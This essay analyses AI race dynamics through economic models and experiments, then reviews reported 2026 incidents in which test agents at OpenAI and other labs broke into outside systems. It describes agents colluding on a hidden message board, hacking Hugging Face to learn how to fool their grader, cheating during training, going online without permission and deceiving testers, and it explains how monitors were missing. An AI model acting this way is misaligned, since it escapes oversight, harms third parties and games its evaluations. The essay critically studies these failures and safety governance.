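Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition raises risk in an industry of three labs. The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it outperforms human experts in every scientific field. At full speed, a lab uses 50% of its computing power to make its models more capable, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

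Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab understands more when it reaches each dangerous level of capability. But it also spends more months at each level, and every month adds some danger. Under Gan's main assumptions, going slower is safer overall.

Two forces nonetheless keep the labs going fast. They are in a contest for commercial leadership, in which a lab with a year's head start over two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third of the time. They also share the hazard, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. When a lab considers taking one more month, it works out roughly as follows:

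1. Waiting a month for its money costs the lab 0.25% of what it stands to gain.
2. Falling a month behind its rivals lowers its chance of the prize, which costs it another 2.5%.
3. The delay is worth 2.75% to the lab only if it removes that much danger. But the lab controls only a third of the industry's danger, so the month has to be valuable enough that, if all three labs took it, the total hazard would fall by three times as much, or about 8.3%.

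Labs have more reason to slow down under a common rule, a single limit that binds every competing developer. If all three labs slow down together, none has to worry about falling behind, and together they count the whole reduction in danger. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25%, one thirty-third of the reduction a racing lab would require. Under the common rule that is best for the labs as a group, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

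| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule pace | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | 57% |
| Racing labs, each with 25% on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| No prize for speed, but hazard still shared | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

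Under the best common rule, labs would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is very close to a ban. They would still finish in under six years, but only because Gan assumes that their total computing power doubles every six months. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay would leave the risk at 47%, so most of the benefit comes from a delay much longer than governments have shown any sign of requiring.

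If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75.0% to 53.6%. Safer technology makes speed less dangerous for the labs, so they would stop using computing power to serve customers and put the remaining 75% into capability. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the risk would be 4.1%.

Better alignment research has a similar effect. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept to their old pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66%. If the research became twice as productive, the risk would fall to 44%, compared with 32% at the old pace. So in this model, alignment research still reduces the risk substantially without regulation, though the labs' faster pace cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction.

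Audits have the same limitation as a safety quota if they leave each lab free to choose its speed, as the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does. They may get a lab to do more safety work, but a month's lead is still worth as much to the lab as before. Gan does not model how good the auditors are, but this limitation holds even if they are excellent.

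Restraint by one lab achieves about 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. The rivals slow down a little, from 50% to 35%, partly because they have less to gain over a lab that has fallen back. UChicago Harris also reports that competitors should slow down when a firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, whether they do depends on the size of the prize. When it is small compared with the rest of the labs' business, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

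#### Why publishing everything would slow the labs down

In this model, openness slows research down, although people usually expect it to do the opposite. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would move everyone forward by the same amount, so the lab would receive a third of the benefit of going faster and a third of the danger. It would therefore weigh the two as the whole industry would, and all the labs would slow to the common-rule pace without being forced to.

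Gan's model is an interesting explanation of why secrecy feeds a race, but it is hardly a plan for stopping one. The result applies to publishing research, not to releasing open-weight models, and it requires publication to be complete and instant. A lag of a few months would give the publishing lab a head start again, and secret research would bring back the race. The findings would also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. The only danger in the model is AI escaping control, so it also leaves out what criminals might do with the published findings.

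#### Where the numbers come from

Gan assumed the inputs to this model rather than estimating them from data. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are its members' judgments. Gan also decided that racing labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. The model therefore shows what would have to be true if labs raced this hard, but it cannot be evidence that they do.

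A common rule reduces risk by less if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is lower. If that chance is 25% instead of 75%, the rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing the contest between labs accounts for about 65% of the gap between racing and a common rule at 75%, but 44% at 25%, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the contest and the shared hazard. At 25%, the larger problem is therefore that each lab ignores the danger it creates for the others. This difference matters to a government choosing between a speed limit and a law that makes labs pay for the harm they do. If the chance is below about 12%, no contest, however strong, produces the assumed behaviour, because labs would already devote more than half their computing power to capability without one. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%, although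 those researchers were not asked about a full-speed takeoff.

### People and language models in the same race

Two experiments in 2026 put players into a simple race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, each running a company. In every round, a safe move took a company forward one step, while an unsafe move took it one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company in front when it ended won 100 points, compared with the one or two points it usually earned in a round. But the winner's chance of losing everything rose with how often it had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

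The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60% (a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations). People who disliked risk in a separate test didn't play more safely either. But players took more risks, by about a third of a standard deviation, when the maximum risk was 10%, a condition the researchers added later.

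The findings about competition came from exploring the data afterwards. A player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one. In the form of analysis the researchers had registered, this association was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe moves is even weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe move. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's opening move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those further ahead were more likely to make another.

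The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because everyone in it had a competitor and no comparison group played alone for the same rewards. It is better evidence that people become reckless when their rivals are than that competition itself makes them reckless. The setback also hit only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no externality.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and compared 420 of their plays with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe move 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Each model tended to play much the same way every time, while people played in nearly every possible way.

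The models' choices are weak evidence of what executives would do. When the instructions described a company's boss as a risk-taker rather than as very cautious, a model's share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own attitude to risk made almost no difference. The models may also not always have understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model from another family, it remembered the rules 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in races of three, four and five players, so adding competitors did not steadily increase its unsafe play, although the rewards also changed with the number of players.

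Still, some language models were nearly five times as reckless as others in the two-player game, even though they all faced the same rules and rewards. Race models generally assume that players in the same position will make the same choice. If companies vary even half as much as these language models, who runs the leading developer matters as well as how many rivals it has.

### What would reverse these results

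Race models apply only if the first company to arrive gains an advantage. Askell and colleagues admit that this may not be true in AI, because a later company can copy the leader's research and avoid its mistakes. They also note that some studies of other industries find that latecomers often do better. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

Without a strong first-mover advantage, competition can even make companies too slow to release AI systems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider two firms that can each release a system now or test it privately and wait. Because the systems are similar, each firm learns something about the safety of its own system if the other releases first. When private tests are unreliable, each firm may therefore wait for its rival to release, even though both would profit more if they released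 together. When the tests are good and the first firm to release gets a much larger share of the market, they rush instead. They can also rush when each firm releases early only because it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, which is reasonable for a faulty chatbot but not for a system that has escaped its developer's control.

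In the models of Armstrong, Polborn and Gan, all developers share the same view of how risk depends on care, but the leaders of real AI companies clearly don't. A developer that thinks the danger is tiny will behave much like one that strongly wants to win, and in Polborn's model that developer sets the level of care for everyone. Disagreement would then make a race worse than these models suggest. It would also make persuasion more useful, because convincing the least worried developer of the danger would slow all of them.

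Much of this work leaves out customers. In Gan's model, what a lab earns from customers during the takeoff has no effect on its decision. The model therefore excludes the best argument for the market, which is that aligned models sell better. We can use it to study how hard labs might race if alignment brought them no customers, but not to find out whether alignment does bring them customers.

The results depend above all on the assumption that safety slows development. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each unit of safety loses a developer one unit of speed, but their reasoning works for any rate. If the score is *c* − *t* × *s*, where *t* is the speed lost per unit of safety, or the alignment tax, the leader's safety level becomes Δ / (*t* × *e*). The leader with an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, which chose a safety level of 0.4, would choose 0.8 if researchers halved *t* and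 total safety if they reduced it to 0.4. If safety made the system better, so that *t* was negative, every team would choose total safety without enforcement. Lowering the alignment tax can therefore have the same effect as a rule requiring safety.

The closer the race, the further the price of safety has to fall before the leader is totally safe. If the lead is 0.01 instead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is only 0.05 at a price of 0.4, and it is totally safe only if the price drops to 0.02. Developers that are nearly level will drop even a minor precaution to avoid falling behind. A wide lead lets a careful developer take precautions and stay ahead, but it also means that everyone else depends on the leader being careful.

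Only some safety measures slow developers down. Training on human feedback helped them compete, but an extra three months of testing delays a release, which slows a developer down unless it can do other useful work in the meantime. Keeping a capable model away from the company's own researchers slows work on the next one. The race models apply to measures that slow developers down, but even then it can be hard to tell what a company has given up. A simple race model would not predict that OpenAI would scrap GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned release, while competing hard with Anthropic and Google. But a deceptive model is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales.

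## What have AI companies done with safety measures they already had?

Race models imply that a developer will drop a precaution that slows it down, especially when a rival is close behind. In 2026, outsiders learned of several occasions when an AI company could have used a safety measure it already had. These cases are the closest thing to a test of the theory. A single case is enough to refute the claim that companies always use the precautions they have, or the claim that they never give up a release for safety, but a handful of cases can't establish how common either behaviour is. Neglected precautions usually become public only when something goes wrong, and cautious decisions only when the company or a journalist reveals them.

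### The warnings at OpenAI

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security protocols. The New York Times, which saw the emails, reported this in September in a story carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

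Outsiders seldom get such direct evidence that a company put its schedule ahead of a precaution. The evidence that competition set the schedule is weaker. A company can also hurry to please its investors or bring in revenue, and the reply, as the Times reported it, doesn't mention competitors. The employees also may not have had in mind the kind of test that went wrong in July.

The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published a longer version of the story, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). In it, employees say that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

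The emails were not the only warning. In the technical report it published in August, OpenAI describes several more:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | Leaders who handled later alerts did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | Monitoring software flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
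| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Monitoring software flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and, a day later, connected them to the break-in at Hugging Face |

By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

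Three outside researchers then spent a combined six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the software that would grade their work. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked.

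### The precautions that were switched off

OpenAI already had tools that might have caught the agents. One was chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads an agent's written reasoning and flags anything alarming. OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its main training runs and on most of the coding agents its staff used, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The models also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain the versions customers use. In a test OpenAI devised afterwards, giving a model ChatGPT's normal set-up could make it over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure.

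There was a good reason to switch off some of these protections, since the tests measured how well the models could hack, and a model that refuses to try shows little about its ability. But that reason applies only to protections that change what the model does. A monitor that only reads a model's reasoning and alerts a human if something looks wrong need not affect the result of an honest attempt.

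In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says the monitor was missing because the company had concentrated on its main training runs and its staff's use of frontier models, which it considered the riskiest work. Monitoring now covers much more of the company's work, and OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being watched. If those models accounted for a tenth of a company's computing, monitoring them would take about 2% of the total. That is a noticeable share, but OpenAI soon lost more through delayed research.

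OpenAI may be exaggerating how easily it could have prevented the break-in. It improved its monitor using findings from the investigation, so the version available in July might have missed some of the warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes a separate claim that the customer safeguards OpenAI had at the time would have been enough. Wijk and colleagues did not check either claim, and their investigation did not cover how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to change. They took no payment, but OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

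### A misbehaving model or a careless company?

Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, blames OpenAI. He points out that the tests were meant to see whether AI systems could get round restrictions and hack into servers. In his view, the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness", not a rogue agent. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) attribute more of the problem to the technology, and warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

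Newport blames the models too little. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those active on the message board at its height quickly joined in. A few refused, so the models were evidently able to refuse. OpenAI's training had probably made such misconduct more likely. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes an agent that exploited a security flaw to copy the program it was supposed to recreate, and was rewarded for completing the task. OpenAI found that this sort of cheating had become more common during training.

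But OpenAI was at fault too. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and a company that doesn't monitor such a model might not align it either.

Competition may explain some of the neglect, but OpenAI also had long-standing bad habits. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that five people told Reuters staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The commercial race between chatbots had not yet begun. In July 2026, when the security firm Hacktron showed OpenAI a way into its systems, Stuckey scorned the lengths the researchers had gone to. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Fixing a flaw that someone else has found hardly delays the next model, so fear of rivals is a poor explanation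 for that reaction.

Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of Abundant Security, blames both competition and carelessness. According to 凤凰网, he said that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a research lab that had grown astonishingly fast and cared more about beating its competitors than protecting its own infrastructure. The two causes need different remedies, since a rule that applied to every company would ease the pressure from competitors but wouldn't make a careless company check its monitors.

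### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other companies' models also got into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

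The available precaution was to make sure the test was cut off from the outside world. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone skipped this to save time, so it looks more like an accident than a response to competition. Anthropic also faulted the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and for pursuing their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

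Anthropic's models had been told something false about where they were, and a well-aligned model could conceivably make the same mistake if the evidence were ambiguous enough. Many of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knew that they were attacking a real company. OpenAI's organisational failure also looks worse, because its staff had several warnings and restarted the tests. However, most of what is known about Anthropic's incidents comes from Anthropic itself, and no reporter has published its employees' emails.

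Less is known about Meta and Google. Meta confirmed an incident of its own, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). 凤凰网 reported that models at Anthropic, Meta and Google all attacked outside systems without their developers' knowledge. So each company's monitoring was too weak or too slow to stop a real intrusion, but that alone doesn't show whether anyone had decided against better monitoring.

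OpenAI has the most known cases, with about a dozen in which its systems broke into other organisations or tried to. A company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the count is a poor measure of who is most careless. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, told the Times that OpenAI's safety measures and training practices were especially bad, but that its competitors were not much better.

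### When companies held back

OpenAI did far more after the break-in than after the earlier warnings. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful work, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or in tests. If the monitor raises its most serious alarm, staff are now expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the largest planned training run did not restart until 28 August, more than five weeks after the company had traced the attack to its own agents.

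OpenAI's pause fits poorly with the simplest race model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause a few days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI slowed down even though its closest rival publicly refused to. A supporter of the race models could reply that Anthropic behaved as the models predict, since OpenAI's restraint did not make Anthropic stop.

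In September, OpenAI disclosed that the new precautions had failed to keep its latest model off the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. It again paused training of its most advanced models.

Days later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and which people expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI already had a set of alignment tests with a standard for release, and the model failed them. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model was highly deceptive and inclined to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The fault was technical, and this time the company acted on the test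 results.

It is hard to judge how much OpenAI lost by this decision. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so it already had new products to offer. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so customers waited only a little longer for an improved model. GPT-6.2 Astra later had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so the delay may also have improved the product.

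In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases more generally, beyond this cancellation. The company has an interest in appearing careful, and outsiders cannot calculate how much time it has given up without knowing when the models would otherwise have come out. Still, admitting to slower releases gives customers and investors a reason to look elsewhere, which makes the statement more credible than a general promise to put safety first.

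Anthropic had already held back a model in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic had a genuine reason for caution, even if the restriction also brought publicity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

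The danger in this case was mostly misuse, which even an aligned model can assist, so the solution was to restrict who could use the model or what it would do for them. Anthropic restricted the users in April. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for everyone, but limited what it would do. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), new safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had delayed general sales of its most capable kind of model by about two months. This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay, but little evidence of what Anthropic would do if the safeguards took two years.

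### Was anybody watching?

If companies hold back only when outsiders are watching, their restraint may not last once the attention fades. OpenAI was getting plenty of attention by the end of August. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. But Europe's reporting rules may not have covered the model mainly responsible for the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

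The order of events at OpenAI fits the idea that publicity matters. After the private warnings in May, June and early July, the company at most made repairs. After Hugging Face went public with the break-in, OpenAI stopped training its newest models and rewrote its rules. But the break-in was also far more serious than anything before it, and a company that cared only about the damage might have responded the same way. Because the harm and the publicity came together, their effects can't be separated in this case. The other developers' disclosures are more suggestive of an effect from publicity. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced their incidents after OpenAI did, and some of them might plausibly have said nothing otherwise, or never looked for incidents.

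Public pressure is a weaker explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so it had decided before anyone outside the company was demanding a decision about that model. But less than ten weeks had passed since OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, and releasing a model it had found deceptive in its own tests would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its reputation.

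The Hugging Face scandal cannot explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months earlier. Anthropic may have had other outsiders in mind, including governments. By the time OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6, the White House was concerned enough about security to ask for a staggered release, as Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. A company that expects officials to intervene may prefer to restrict a model on its own terms. There is no direct evidence that this was Anthropic's motive in April.

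In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The good outcome supports his point better than a bad one would. Everyone outside OpenAI depended on the company to run honest tests, set a sensible standard and accept the result, and they learned from a newspaper that it had done so. If it had quietly lowered the standard, they might never have found out.

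### Could the staff stop it?

Employees are usually the first to know when a company neglects a precaution. At OpenAI in 2026, how much they could do about it depended on their position. The two who sent the emails could complain about the monitoring but couldn't change it, and the team that saw the agents misbehaving in May did not get word to the people who would need it in July. Jain's team, by contrast, ran tests that could block a release, and one test did. After the break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Those rules would directly address the failure in May if employees felt safe using them.

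On 9 October, less than two weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides disagree about why. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

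The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside group two of the Hugging Face investigators came from. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

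Outsiders can't decide between these accounts without seeing the messages, and both could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and researchers can break those rules with good intentions. Either way, colleagues who are unsure how much they may tell an outside evaluator have reason to say less, and an evaluator that relies on the company's cooperation will then learn less. The law may protect some whistleblowers, but employees who must consider legal protection before raising a concern can no longer easily give the kind of informal warning that might have stopped the tests in May.

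The dismissals do not prove that OpenAI punishes dissent. Jain publicly described the faults of a flagship model and the company backed her decision. The employees who spoke anonymously to the Times evidently still thought it worth the risk. But staff could not overrule the executives in any of these cases. This kind of internal check works when the people in charge want to hear warnings, so it is least reliable where they do not, which is also where it is most needed.

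## Can companies hold themselves to safety promises without a government?

Executives who break a public safety promise damage their reputations, whereas they can overrule their own safety staff in private. Since 2023, AI companies have signed at least four joint safety agreements, as well as publishing their own policies. These commitments are voluntary, so nobody can fine a company for breaking one. A company will keep such a promise only if doing so benefits the company or its leaders are conscientious, and whether it benefits may depend on what rivals do.

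### When two rivals would slow down by themselves

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, both face a hazard, which is a yearly rate of disaster. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

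A firm's own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at a rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed makes them shrink at a smaller rate β. If both go at full speed, both firms' profits therefore grow at α − β. The paper compares racing, in which the firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they advance along the threshold together and a firm that is ahead lets the other catch up. The outcome depends on the hazard:

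- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race. This is the growth that each gives up when both pace, and it is worth more to them than the safety.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing isn't. This is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races on, and avoiding the danger is worth even that.
- Between the two figures, the firms may end up racing or pacing.

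If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the formulas use the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

In an invented example, α is 50% a year, β is 30% and safety advances at half its full speed. The lower cutoff is 10% a year and the upper cutoff is 25%. At a hazard of 9% a year, a disaster is more likely than not within eight years, yet both firms prefer racing to pacing, so better communication wouldn't help. The firms lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted everyone else's losses.

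Between 10% and 25%, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. The paper works through a case in this range, with different numbers. A leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the leader racing. If the leader expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would wait. A credible public promise could therefore change the outcome in this range, even without a penalty for breaking it.

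Pacing also depends on where the firms start. If their models are already far too capable for existing safety measures, the firms face a long pause, and the models stay dangerous throughout it. The leading firm then prefers to keep racing. Even when the pause is short, the leader has to give up its lead, which is hard for a company that has used that lead to attract investors.

### Why faster safety research may not end the race

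Suppose alignment research went so well that safety advanced almost as fast as the companies could. Racing would then disappear if the hazard jumped to a fixed level as soon as a firm passed the threshold. In the invented example, raising the speed of safety from 50% to 90% of full speed lowers the cutoffs from 10% to 2% and from 25% to 5%, and they approach zero as safety approaches full speed.

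Fudenberg and Koh get a different result when the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Racing firms then outpace safety research so slowly that they face little danger for years. Faster safety research reduces what a firm gains by racing, but it also reduces the danger by a similar proportion. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium however close safety research comes to full speed, unless the hazard rises steeply enough.

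Suppose safety advances at 99% of full speed, the firms discount future profits by 30% a year, and each year's worth of development beyond the threshold adds four percentage points to the yearly hazard. After ten years of racing, the firms are about five weeks ahead of safety, and there is a 2% chance that disaster has struck. After fifty years the chance is 39%, but firms this impatient give almost no weight to profits that far away. Racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the firms could get stuck racing even though pacing would give both of them nearly 2% more.

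Technical progress may not make enforcement unnecessary. Faster research widens the range of dangers over which companies could restrain themselves, but they may still fail to do so unless safety keeps up completely. In this model, if safety did keep up completely, no company could get ahead of it, so there would be nothing to enforce.

Some of the model's other assumptions favor the companies, however. Both firms know where the threshold is, and it protects them equally, so neither can save money by leaving out a known safety measure. Real developers can save money this way, as OpenAI did with its monitors. The model also has only two firms, and their spending doesn't affect how fast safety advances. A company that paid for much of the world's alignment research could argue that it must race to earn the revenue it needs to raise *g*.

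### What rivals cannot see

Real companies can see the models their rivals release, but not the ones their rivals use internally. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their theoretical model by giving each firm a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which its rival can't observe the capability. A firm that promised to pace can then race in secret for the length of the delay. When the rival finds out, it may start racing too, but the firm that cheated keeps the lead it has built.

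In the invented example, the paper's formula implies that pacing can hold at a 12% hazard only if the delay is about eight months or less. At 15% the limit rises to about 22 months, because companies are less tempted to race when racing is more dangerous. Pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and holds at any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff.

A rival watching only OpenAI's products would have learned nothing about the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. A company that wants rivals to believe its promises would have reason to do this, but it would have to accept an outsider knowing its secrets.

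### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments at the White House. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks, guard the trained parameters of unreleased models against theft, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

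In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

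A zero in this study might mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without saying so. Companies have some reason to be discreet about security in particular. But a promise does little to reassure a rival if nobody can see whether it is kept, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the reason to make a promise is to reassure the rival.

The commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would describe which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep the risks below limits it had set for itself.

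| When | Seoul signatories that published a framework |
|---|---|
| Before the summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| June 2024 | Naver |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |
| August 2025 | xAI (a fuller version) |

The cluster in February 2025 suggests that a deadline can work without a penalty, at least when the promise is to publish a document, though it didn't work on every company. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was still recommending that Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, and Z.ai of China publish a full framework. Both had signed in Seoul, Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu.

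### The promise to pause

Publishing a framework is easy, but a company that keeps a promise to stop work could lose its place in the industry. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its September 2023 policy. It said it would pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety measures, and wait until the measures caught up, whatever its competitors were doing.

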